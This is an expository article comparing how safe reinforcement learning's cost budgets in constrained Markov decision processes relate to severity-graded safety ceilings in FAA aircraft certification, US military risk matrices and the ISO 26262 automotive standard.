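# Probability ceilings graded by severity and single cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

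## Two ways to state a safety requirement

Engineers who build dangerous machines often set a separate limit on how frequently each kind of harm may happen. Aviation regulators, for example, accept that an airliner will sometimes jolt its passengers but require that it almost never crash, and they set a number for each. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical feedback and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Researchers who want such a program to be safe usually add up the harm it does and limit the average total, so minor and severe harms count towards the same limit.

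Suppose a manufacturer wants to use reinforcement learning to train a controller that flies a passenger aircraft. A clumsy correction in turbulence could make passengers queasy, a sharper one could injure someone not wearing a seat belt, and a violent one could kill someone in the aisle. The controller could also crash the aircraft. Before training starts, the manufacturer has to write down what will count as safe enough.

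### A ceiling for each harm

The manufacturer could draw up a table of severity classes, which are categories of harm defined by how bad their effects are. Each class has a ceiling, the highest probability or rate allowed for a harm of that class. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes such a table for makers of large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It has four classes of harmful failure (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic), with ceilings that fall from about one in a thousand per flight hour to about one in a billion. Each of the controller's four harms belongs to a different class: discomfort is minor, an ordinary injury is major, a death or serious injury among a few passengers is hazardous, and a crash that kills many is catastrophic. The FAA applies the ceiling to each failure condition, meaning each specific way in which failures affect the aircraft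 or the people in it. For simplicity, the controller in this example has exactly one failure condition per class.

An engineer checks a controller against the table by comparing each of the four rates with its ceiling, and rejects the controller if any rate is too high. An unusually smooth ride does not raise the ceiling for crashes.

The table's unit, "probability per flight hour", is really a rate, the expected number of events per hour. Under the FAA's definition, the analyst predicts how many times the failure condition will occur over the operating life of every aircraft of the type, then divides by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a fleet will fly ten million hours and the analyst predicts 40 occurrences, the result is four in a million per flight hour.

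### A reward, a cost signal and a budget

The manufacturer could also state the requirement in the terms of the training method. At each step the controller observes a state (altitude, speed, attitude and so on) and takes an action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode. After each step the environment, here a flight simulator, returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, perhaps based on fuel savings and punctuality. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

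The reward need not account for harm. Many designers have included harm by subtracting a penalty, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons not to in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. A penalty that is too small yields an unsafe policy, and one that is too large may yield a policy that has learned nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't include any requirement to stay safe during training. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the first problem. With a penalty of 100 for each collision, a policy may still collide if the manoeuvre earns more than 100 in reward elsewhere.

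Safe reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward. At each step, the environment outputs a number for harm, called the cost signal. A budget limits the expected total of that signal over an episode. This lets the designer state the permitted amount of harm directly instead of guessing how large a penalty for harm to include in the reward.

The standard name for the resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier. Suppose there are k cost signals, c_1 to c_k, with budgets d_1 to d_k. The problem is then to choose the policy π that will

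maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1 to k.

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward under the policy, and J_ci(π) is the expected total of the i-th cost. Both are averages over everything uncertain, including the weather, the starting conditions and the policy's own random choices. All k inequalities must hold together, so staying under one budget cannot make up for exceeding another. Ray and colleagues describe each budget d_i as a hyperparameter that a human selects. That person could copy the number from a safety table.

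If the manufacturer gives the controller four cost signals, one for each harm, and sets each budget equal to the corresponding ceiling, the CMDP includes every ceiling in the table.

### One cost is a choice

Work on multiple constraints, indicated by the k in that definition, dates back to at least 1989, when *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* appeared in *Operations Research*. The paper studies how to maximise long-run average reward under K separate limits on average cost. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and under a condition on how the states connect, it proves that some optimal policy chooses at random in at most K states and takes a fixed action in each of the others. Each extra limit therefore raises this bound by only one state.

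Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write a CMDP as a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its variables measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each further budget adds one inequality, so the added burden is modest in theory. Bista's textbook works through an example in which a group of drones provides a communications network, with separate cost signals for slow delivery of urgent data, a battery below 15%, two drones too close together, and excessive radio interference.

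Yet papers in this literature mostly use a single cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, present the standard problem with one cost and one limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to a set of cost functions but gives only one inequality. This shorthand is harmless for many purposes, since a method that handles one constraint often extends to several. But when the environment itself reports only one number for several kinds of harm, the single cost is no longer shorthand. Such a number is an aggregate cost, a single signal that either adds up several kinds of harm or records only that some harm occurred. The formalism doesn't require an aggregate cost; whoever builds the environment chooses to use one.

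A single cost budget may appeal to researchers partly because of how they can train a policy to meet it. An aircraft has far too many possible states to write out the linear programme, so researchers commonly use a Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty that adjusts automatically. The method multiplies the cost by a weight, called the multiplier, subtracts the result from the reward, and trains the policy on the difference. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is within it, but never drops below zero.

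Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that a policy can break its constraints while the multiplier is still settling. The same method extends to several costs, with one multiplier for each, as in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026). Only experiments can show how well several multipliers work together in practice.

### From totals to probabilities

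A budget limits an expected total cost, and a ceiling limits a probability or a rate. The two become comparable if the cost signal takes only the values 0 and 1. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) uses such a signal, assigning 1 to each step that ends in an unsafe state and 0 to every other step. The expected total over an episode is then the expected number of violations. If a controller injures one passenger in every thousand episodes, the expected number of injuries per episode is 0.001.

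An expected count is still a different thing from the probability that the event happens at all. Write N for the number of events in an episode. Then

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + …

The first term on the right is the probability of at least one event, and the remaining terms come from repeats. The expected count is therefore never smaller than this probability, and the two are close when repeats are rare.

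The gap between the expected number of events and the probability of at least one depends on how the events arrive. If they arrive independently at a steady average of μ per episode, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). For an average of two events per episode, the probability is about 0.86, far from the expected count. For an average of 0.1 it is about 0.095, and for an average of 0.001 it is 0.0009995, a difference too small to matter in a safety table. A crash ends the episode, so there can be at most one per episode, and the expected count equals the probability.

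Even when an event is rare, its expected total cost can exceed its probability, because events can come in bursts. Suppose that once in a thousand episodes the controller starts to oscillate and shakes the cabin for a full minute, while the simulator reports a cost of 1 every second. The probability of an uncomfortable episode is 0.001, but the expected total is 0.06, sixty times larger. The budget then measures how long the shaking lasts, while the table measures how often it occurs. The designer can fix this by counting each bout of shaking as one event and recording a cost of 1 when it begins.

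If a budget keeps a policy's expected number of injuries below one in a hundred thousand, the probability of any injury is also below that figure. The reverse isn't true, as the shaking cabin shows. More generally, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set of states, but that the two formulations are "not equivalent".

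A designer can also use a cost budget to limit the probability itself. Tangri and Calliess describe charging an episode 1 if its total cost passes some limit and 0 otherwise, so that the expected charge equals the probability of passing the limit. They note that as the permitted probability shrinks, this signal becomes very sparse and estimates based on it become unstable. For the rarest harms in the aviation table, at a rate of one in a billion per hour, a simulator would have to cover about 114,000 years of flight to produce one event on average. It is easy to write down such a budget but infeasible to confirm by simple trial that a policy meets it. The same is true of a ceiling, so this difficulty gives no reason to prefer one way of stating the requirement over the other.

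The comparison with a safety table needs undiscounted totals. Many papers discount costs, multiplying the cost at each successive step by a further factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99 and one step per second, a crash half an hour into the flight would add only about one seventy-millionth to the total, so the total would no longer be a count of anything. The CMDP framework also permits undiscounted totals, and "expected total" refers to these from here on.

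### One episode lasts one hour

The last obstacle is that the units differ. The aviation ceilings apply per flight hour, whereas a budget applies per episode, and an episode can be any length. A budget of one event in ten thousand episodes permits one event every 100,000 hours if each episode lasts ten hours, but one about every 167 hours if each episode lasts a minute.

From here on, one episode lasts one hour of operation. A rate per hour and an expected count per episode are then the same number, so a ceiling and a budget are comparable without conversion. The FAA similarly needs a common unit, and ordinarily divides the probability of a failure on an average flight by the length of that flight in hours. For a failure that matters only in one phase, such as landing, it divides the per-flight probability by one hour, however long the flight, so that hours of cruising do not lower the calculated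 risk.

Both quantities are averages, so they depend on what is being averaged. The FAA's figure is based on an average flight for the aircraft type. A CMDP depends on a distribution of starting states, and Tercan and Ozay study shifts in that distribution, after which the best policy may no longer be the best or even satisfy the constraints. A controller that meets its budget across a year of ordinary weather may exceed it on stormy days. This limitation applies to both the table and the budget, so it can also be set aside when comparing them.

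With the units aligned, the controller's requirement limits four expected counts per hour: discomfort, injury, death or serious injury among a few people, and a crash. Four separate budgets would hold each count to its own ceiling. The simplest aggregate cost is the sum of the four signals, with one budget for the total. Its expected value is the sum of the four rates, so if every rate is below its ceiling, the total is below the sum of the ceilings. Safety depends on whether the converse holds, so that a limit on the sum also enforces the limit on each part.

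## The aviation table: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures

Whether a limit on a total also protects each part depends on how the parts are defined. In the aviation table, the parts are individual failure conditions, each with its own ceiling, and any of the four classes can contain dozens of them. The FAA also imposes requirements unrelated to ceilings, which a cost budget copied from the table would omit.

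Two documents from the last week of August 2024 set out the system. The regulation, 14 CFR 25.1309, is binding, and its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The table is in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, where the FAA describes one acceptable way to show that an aircraft complies, though a manufacturer may propose another.

The regulation states its probability limits for the three worst classes in words. Each major failure condition must be "remote", each hazardous one "extremely remote" and each catastrophic one "extremely improbable". A companion section defines these terms by how often a condition would occur in an airline fleet. A remote condition will not occur on every aircraft of a type, but it may occur several times across a number of them. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet. An extremely improbable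 condition is not expected to occur at all in that time.

The circular assigns numbers to these terms. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. A single major failure condition at its probability ceiling would occur about 500 times in those hours, and a hazardous one about five times. A catastrophic one would have an expected count of 0.05, so it would occur in about one such fleet in twenty.

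### What puts a failure in each class

Engineers classify a failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, the flight crew and everyone else. The last column below gives the ceiling as an average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or fewer functions | Some discomfort | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | 10^-3 |
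| Major | Significantly smaller margins or fewer functions | Distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins or fewer functions | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Too much work or distress to perform tasks reliably | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | 10^-9 |

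A failure with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, has no ceiling.

One effect is enough to put a failure in a class. A fault that overwhelms the pilots is hazardous even if everyone lands unhurt, because the aircraft came close to something worse. A cost signal that counted only injuries would miss much of what the table restricts. The FAA also considers effects on people outside the aircraft, such as a mechanic endangered by a door that opens unexpectedly.

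The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic is less sharp than it looks in the table. Canada's aviation regulator asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic, but the FAA declined because this would have departed from its long-standing practice and from the European definition. The FAA had also proposed a note defining a "small number" of fatal injuries as exactly one, but dropped it after manufacturers objected. Manufacturers have traditionally made this judgement based on the size of the aircraft, the number of people aboard and the size of the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept that. The judgement can matter a great deal because the ceiling changes by a factor of 100 at this boundary.

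According to the circular, several failures that are each minor or major alone may also be hazardous or catastrophic together. Losing a warning light is normally a major failure. But if the crew could survive another system's failure only with a warning, losing both that system and its warning is catastrophic, and the combination must be extremely improbable. A cost signal that assigned a fixed amount to each fault would give the pair only the sum of the two amounts. To reflect the table, the signal would have to treat the combination as a separate event.

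### How exact the ceilings are

The circular gives each ceiling as "on the order of" a power of ten, and allows estimates to exceed it by a factor of two for remote conditions and three for the two rarer categories. The estimated probability may therefore be as high as 2 × 10^-5 for a major failure condition, 3 × 10^-7 for a hazardous one and 3 × 10^-9 for a catastrophic one. The FAA may accept a larger factor in particular cases. It allows this leeway because data on component failures are rarely precise enough for an accurate estimate.

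The table also gives a lower end for most of the ranges, such as 10^-7 down to 10^-9 for hazardous conditions. A design whose failure probability is below the range still complies, so only the upper end is a constraint.

For minor failures, the upper figure of 10^-3 is only a reference. The regulation sets no probability requirement for them, and the circular requires no calculation from the manufacturer. The FAA considers that current airliners meet the figure just by following common industry practice. For major failures, a manufacturer can often rely on the service record of similar equipment or on a qualitative argument. Hazardous and catastrophic failures usually need a detailed analysis that is both qualitative and quantitative.

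The work of proof is therefore concentrated on the rarest events, which a simulator would almost never produce.

### Where one in a billion came from

The figure of 10^-9 dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and the FAA tells its history in an appendix to the circular. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, as opposed to other causes. It concluded that systems should cause severe accidents at a rate below one in ten million flight hours:

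10^-6 × 1/10 = 10^-7 per flight hour.

This was a limit on the sum of all catastrophic failure conditions. The Concorde standard gave no separate number for any one of them.

The total proved hard to use. To check it, someone had to analyse every catastrophic hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the British authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

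10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The European counterpart of the circular, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, repeats the derivation and acknowledges that its weakest step, the figure of 100 conditions, was assumed "arbitrarily" because nobody could tell whether a design met the total until all the systems had been analysed together.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 in the first version of its circular, *AC 25-1309-1*, but with fewer categories. A middle category called "essential" covered what the British had separated into major and hazardous. Later FAA guidance implied a "severe major" category without giving it a separate ceiling. Formally, a failure that might kill a few passengers had the same ceiling, 10^-5, as one that might bruise them, so the looser of the two limits applied to both. The FAA did not add the hazardous class to the regulation until 2024, although manufacturers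 had used it for years based on a 2002 draft. The change lowered the formal ceiling for hazardous failures by a factor of 100.

The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to extend the 10^-9 ceiling, which the British derived for large airliners, to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. The divisor of 100 was a guess at how many catastrophic failure conditions a large airliner has. If a small electric aircraft had only 20, the same ceiling would limit their combined probability to 2 × 10^-8, which is five times stricter than the British target.

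### A ceiling for each condition or a budget for the class

Write p_i for the rate of the i-th catastrophic failure condition, and n for the number of such conditions. The British authority started with a limit on the sum,

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n ≤ 10^-7,

and replaced it with n separate limits,

p_i ≤ 10^-9 for every i.

If n is at most 100, meeting the separate limits guarantees meeting the original one. The converse does not hold. If one hazard had a rate of 10^-7 and the others never occurred, the sum would still be within its limit, but that hazard would exceed its own limit by a factor of 100.

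A designer who wants one crash budget for the learned controller faces the same problem. The earlier example gave the controller a single way to crash, but a real controller could stall the aircraft, fly it into a hillside or overload its wings. Suppose it has 100 ways to crash, each a separate failure condition.

A budget of 10^-9 for the whole class would keep every rate within its ceiling, but it would be 100 times stricter than the original British total. It would rule out a controller that kept each of the 100 rates at half its ceiling, since those rates add up to 5 × 10^-8, fifty times the budget.

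Every controller that meets the ceilings would also meet a budget of 10^-7. So would a controller that stalled at a rate of 10^-7 and never crashed in any other way, because a single hazard could use the entire budget.

No single budget between 10^-9 and 10^-7 reproduces the table exactly. Any budget above 10^-9 lets some hazard exceed its ceiling, and any below 10^-7 rejects some controller that meets all 100 ceilings. An exact match requires 100 separate budgets.

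It is less clear that the table is the better standard here. If all crashes are equally bad, passengers have no reason to care what causes one, and a budget for the total lets the manufacturer reduce risk wherever that is cheapest. The British authority began with a total but gave it up because it was hard to check. With separate ceilings, the engineers responsible for one system can test their own work without waiting for everyone else's figures. But separate ceilings don't limit the total if the guess of 100 catastrophic conditions is too low. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at its ceiling, would have a total rate of 3 × 10^-7.

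The total probability of failure that the ceilings allow also depends on how the analyst divides failures into conditions. Each condition can have many causes, and the analyst must add up the probabilities of every combination of failures that leads to it. Someone who relabelled ten causes of the same effect as ten separate conditions would get ten times the allowance. The FAA's method discourages this by starting from the aircraft's functions and the effects of losing them, and only then looking for causes.

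So the British derivation does support adding up harms, but only harms of one severity. Minor failures and crashes never entered the same sum.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

In addition to setting the ceiling, the FAA forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic failure condition. Engineers must assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. This principle is older than the 10^-9 figure. It is why the Concorde standard gave no number for individual catastrophic conditions. When the British later introduced the number, they did not apply it to single failures.

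The FAA inadvertently removed the explicit requirement from the general regulation in 1970. Manufacturers kept following it, and the FAA restored it in 2024.

Two invented designs show why a budget can't replace this requirement. In the first, the aircraft depends on one actuator, a device that moves a control surface, and crashes if it fails. The actuator's failure rate is 10^-10 per hour. In the second, the aircraft has two actuators that fail independently, and it needs only one of them. Each fails with a probability of 10^-5 in a given hour, so both fail in that hour with a probability of 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10. If every flight lasts an hour and mechanics check both actuators beforehand, the two designs have the same expected number of crashes, so any budget on expected crashes treats them alike. The FAA, however, would reject the single actuator and could accept the pair.

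Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two actuators that share a power supply may fail together, so the second provides much less protection than calculated.

A narrow exception covers a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen. The manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to show that a failure qualifies.

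The FAA now excludes certain flight control jams from the table because manufacturers were generally unable to show that they are extremely improbable. Except in the moments before touchdown, the manufacturer must assume that such a jam will happen and show that the aircraft can still land safely. Any further failures that would prevent a safe landing after the jam must have a combined probability of no more than one in a thousand.

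An expected cost weights each failure by its probability, whereas these requirements treat the failure as certain. The designer of a learned controller could imitate them by starting simulated flights with a component already broken and requiring the controller to keep the aircraft from crashing. Each component's failure would need its own test, because it would barely affect an average over ordinary flights.

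### Failures that nobody notices

A latent failure produces no warning and goes unnoticed when it happens, so an aircraft may fly for months with a backup that no longer works. One more failure could then bring it down. The FAA gives the example of Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed in 1991 after such a pair of failures in a thrust reverser, the mechanism that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing. Regulators then required a third lock on the system, so that three failures would have to coincide instead of two.

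The 2024 regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they remain hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its ceilings even with the latent failure already present.

Stricter limits apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden (latent) for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that, once a latent failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is remote, on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour. The latent failures that could combine with any given active failure may have a total probability of at most 1/1000. A design at both numerical limits would have a catastrophe rate of 10^-5 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per flight hour, ten times the ceiling, so it must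 come in below at least one of them.

In an FAA example, seven combinations of failures can each cause the same catastrophic failure condition. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour for an average flight of 2.5 hours, so the condition meets its probability ceiling. But three of the combinations break the limits on latent failures.

One of these three combines an active failure with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 per flight and a latent failure with a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour. Mechanics check for the latent failure only every 1,000 hours, so its probability can reach 4 × 10^-3, four times the limit. The probability of both failures is only 10^-9 per flight, but if the latent failure occurs soon after an inspection, that aircraft may spend hundreds of hours one failure away from a crash. Inspecting every 250 hours would bring the probability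 of the latent failure down to the limit.

A designer could express part of this by adding a cost signal that records the time an aircraft spends with a latent failure, and giving that signal its own budget. A budget on crashes cannot express it, because the crash rate in the FAA's example is already low enough. No expected cost can capture the duty to eliminate latent failures where practical, because that duty depends on what other designs were available.

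### What the numbers leave out

Under the circular, a calculated rate of 10^-9 is insufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur, even when the design meets all these requirements. The circular also states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are meant for evaluating hazards that engineers can treat statistically, as one part of a larger assessment.

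The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under the whole approach have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the approach but much weaker evidence for the ceilings alone, because no fleet has flown with the ceilings but without redundancy, inspections and engineering judgement.

Some causes of accidents cannot be given a useful probability. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. For design mistakes in complex systems, including their software, it points manufacturers to development assurance, a planned process of specifying, checking and testing that is more rigorous when the possible consequences are more severe.

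If the learned controller flies into a stall because its training never covered a certain kind of gust, the circular's closest term for the fault is a development error, since no component has broken. A manufacturer that set a budget of 10^-9 for the controller's own decisions would be applying the number to a kind of fault that the FAA addresses mainly through the development process.

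## Risk matrices in defence and road vehicles

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each severity class of harm. Weapons programmes and car makers also sort harms by severity, but they mostly apply the classes more loosely. They combine severity with other factors, and the result usually determines who has to approve a risk or how carefully engineers have to work.

### Who may accept a risk

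The US military's scheme is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which applies to anything from a missile to a building. DeLuca and Vega reported in a Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), that the department amended the standard in September 2023 and that a working group later listed 62 gaps that a new edition might fill. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended text as the latest.

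Engineers first put each hazard into one of four severity categories. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partially disabled for life, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or do at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. The loss of a $10 million drone is therefore in the same category as a death. One death is enough for the catastrophic category, whereas the FAA's catastrophic class starts at two.

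Engineers then judge how likely the mishap is. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an optional appendix suggests the numbers in the table below. Each combination of severity and probability has a risk level.

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10^-1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 10^-2 to 10^-1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
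| Occasional: 10^-3 to 10^-2 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 10^-6 to 10^-3 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 10^-6 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These numbers have no fixed unit. A programme may count mishaps per flight hour, per missile fired, per mile driven or over the life of one item. If an item lasts 10,000 hours, a probability of 10^-6 over its life is 10^-10 per hour, so two programmes that both write 10^-6 can mean rates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

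Officials can accept a risk in any cell of the matrix. The department defines acceptable risk as any risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation, and a separate instruction specifies who that official is. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree to High and Serious risks.

Suppose a fault could kill a mechanic, with a probability of 5 × 10^-4 over the life of the system. The matrix rates this risk Serious. Under a ceiling of 10^-6 the engineers would have to change the design, but under the matrix they can ask the official to accept the risk. If they cut the probability to 10^-7, the risk falls to Medium and somebody still has to accept it. A possible death never rates Low, and the risk is eliminated only if the engineers remove the hazard. The military scheme is stricter than a ceiling in this respect, because a design satisfies a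 ceiling once the probability is low enough.

The department also tells engineers to reduce every remaining risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". In reinforcement learning terms, this is closer to a penalty than a budget, because the amount of safety depends on what the programme would have to give up for it.

Individual units can adapt the matrix with formal approval. An Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, relabels the standard's Serious risks as Medium without changing their probability. A group or division commander can then approve them. The head of the complex approves High risks, and higher safety offices are notified within five working days of the approval.

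The department leaves probability out of its initial classification of software because it considers the failure probability of a single software function too hard to determine. Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control to determine how much analysis and testing it needs. If the learned flight controller flew a military aircraft without a pilot who could intervene, it would fall into the group that needs the most analysis and testing, regardless of the crash rate its designers had estimated.

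### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

The best-known criticism of such tables is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox found that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, when risk is measured as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

The military matrix does this. For example, one hazard could destroy $10 million of equipment with a probability of 10^-6, and another could destroy $9 million with a probability of 9 × 10^-4.

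| | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Cell | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | $10 million | 10^-6 | $10 | Catastrophic, remote | Serious |
| Hazard B | $9 million | 9 × 10^-4 | $8,100 | Critical, remote | Medium |

Hazard B has 810 times the expected loss of hazard A but a lower rating. The $10 million boundary separates two losses of nearly the same size, while the remote level covers two very different probabilities. A manager who worked down the list from the highest rating would spend money on A before B.

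Expected loss is itself an aggregate cost that treats one loss of $10 million as equal to ten losses of $1 million, and there are reasons to think that large losses deserve extra weight. Extra weight would not justify the rating here, however, because hazard B is 900 times as probable as hazard A. A would be worse only if losing $10 million were more than 900 times as bad as losing $9 million.

The objection is much stronger when the severities are far apart. A hazard that could kill one person with a probability of 10^-6 is Serious, and one that could bruise someone with a probability of 9 × 10^-3 is Low. The bruise is 9,000 times as probable, yet many people would accept this ranking because they think a death is worse than 9,000 bruises. Whether the ranking is wrong then depends on an exchange rate between deaths and bruises that Cox's arithmetic assumes.

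Cox also argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be small and severe harms tend to be rare. Any sensible matrix correctly orders two hazards when one is both more probable and more severe. But in safety work the more probable hazard is usually less severe, so the correct order depends on the size of each difference, and the matrix omits most of that information.

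The matrix does pass Cox's minimal test that every risk in the top level should exceed every risk in the bottom one. With the suggested probabilities, the smallest High risk is an expected loss of $10,000 and the largest Low risk is just under $1,000. The reversals involve the levels in between.

Part of the same criticism applies to aviation's ceilings, which also change abruptly from one class to the next. A failure condition that would kill one person at a rate of 9 × 10^-8 per flight hour meets the hazardous ceiling. One that would kill two people at 5 × 10^-9 breaks the catastrophic ceiling, even with the FAA's leeway, although it would cause only a ninth as many deaths on average. These abrupt changes do less harm in aviation, though, because the FAA doesn't use its table to decide which of two hazards to fix first.

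Defenders of matrices reply that the tool is meant for cases where nobody has good numbers. The Department of Defense prefers measured rates where they exist and considers its verbal descriptions "necessary and appropriate" where they don't. An engineer who cannot tell whether a hazard's probability is 10^-5 or 10^-4 can still place it in the remote row, and would gain little from a calculation based on guesses. A matrix also gives specialists from different fields a quick way to agree on which hazards need a senior official's attention.

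This is a fair defence of the matrix as a way to sort hazards. It is weaker when people use the rating to decide how to spend money and the numbers exist, as with hazards A and B. Choosing the row is also hard without data. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison prepared for the US road safety regulator, points out that people are bad at judging the probability of rare events. If no valid figure exists, the most cautious approach is to assume that the event will happen and classify the hazard by severity alone, as DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance, does.

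### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Van Eikema Hommes focused mainly on ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard has four severity classes, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Engineers combine severity with exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and its highest class is E4. Controllability is how well the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm, ranging from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

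The three classes together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, the strictest. Hazards below A get the label QM (quality management), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the examples of an airbag that inflates without cause for ASIL D and the failure of both rear lights for ASIL A.

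For any hazard graded at least S1, E1 and C1, adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step down in exposure or controllability therefore cancels one step up in severity.

Van Eikema Hommes analyses a hazard of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. On a tightly curved exit ramp, the radar may lose sight of the car ahead, so that the system fails to slow down and causes a rear-end collision. The severity is S3. Cars spend little time on exit ramps, so the exposure is E2. The standard's examples suggest that a driver can easily cope when an assistance system is unavailable, so the controllability is C0 or C1. Together these ratings give QM, even though the hazard could kill. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone has shown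 drivers to cope so reliably, since pilots who share control with automation have often become confused about which of them was doing what.

The level also determines how often the hardware may fail. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists targets of 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and C, counting only random hardware failures that violate a safety goal. The first row of the next table describes the exit ramp, and the other rows are invented variations on it.

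| Hazard | Classes | Sum | Level | Target per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit ramp, driver can easily brake | S3, E2, C1 | 6 | QM | None |
| Exit ramp, no driver in the car | S3, E2, C3 | 8 | B | 10^-7 |
| Motorway, driver can easily brake | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | B | 10^-7 |
| Motorway, no time to brake | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D | 10^-8 |
| Motorway, no time to brake, light injuries only | S1, E4, C3 | 8 | B | 10^-7 |

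The first four hazards have the same severity, but their targets range from none to 10^-8. The last hazard would cause only light injuries, yet its target is stricter than that of the potentially fatal hazard on the exit ramp. In practice, the exit ramp alone would not justify treating the cruise control as QM, because ISO 26262 assigns each hazard the level of its worst driving situation.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* treats two of the standard's rules as basic: an S0 hazard is always QM, and raising severity while everything else stays the same never lowers the level.

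The scheme is less lax than the table makes it look, because the targets apply to failures and a ceiling applies to harm. Roughly,

rate of harm = rate of failure × share of time in the dangerous situation × probability that nobody prevents the harm.

If the dangerous situation is always present and nobody can prevent the harm, a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour causes harm at a rate of 10^-8 per hour. If the situation arises 1% of the time and drivers prevent nine accidents in ten, a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour causes the same rate of harm. A regulator could therefore derive different failure targets from a single ceiling on deaths, and those targets would look somewhat like the ISO levels.

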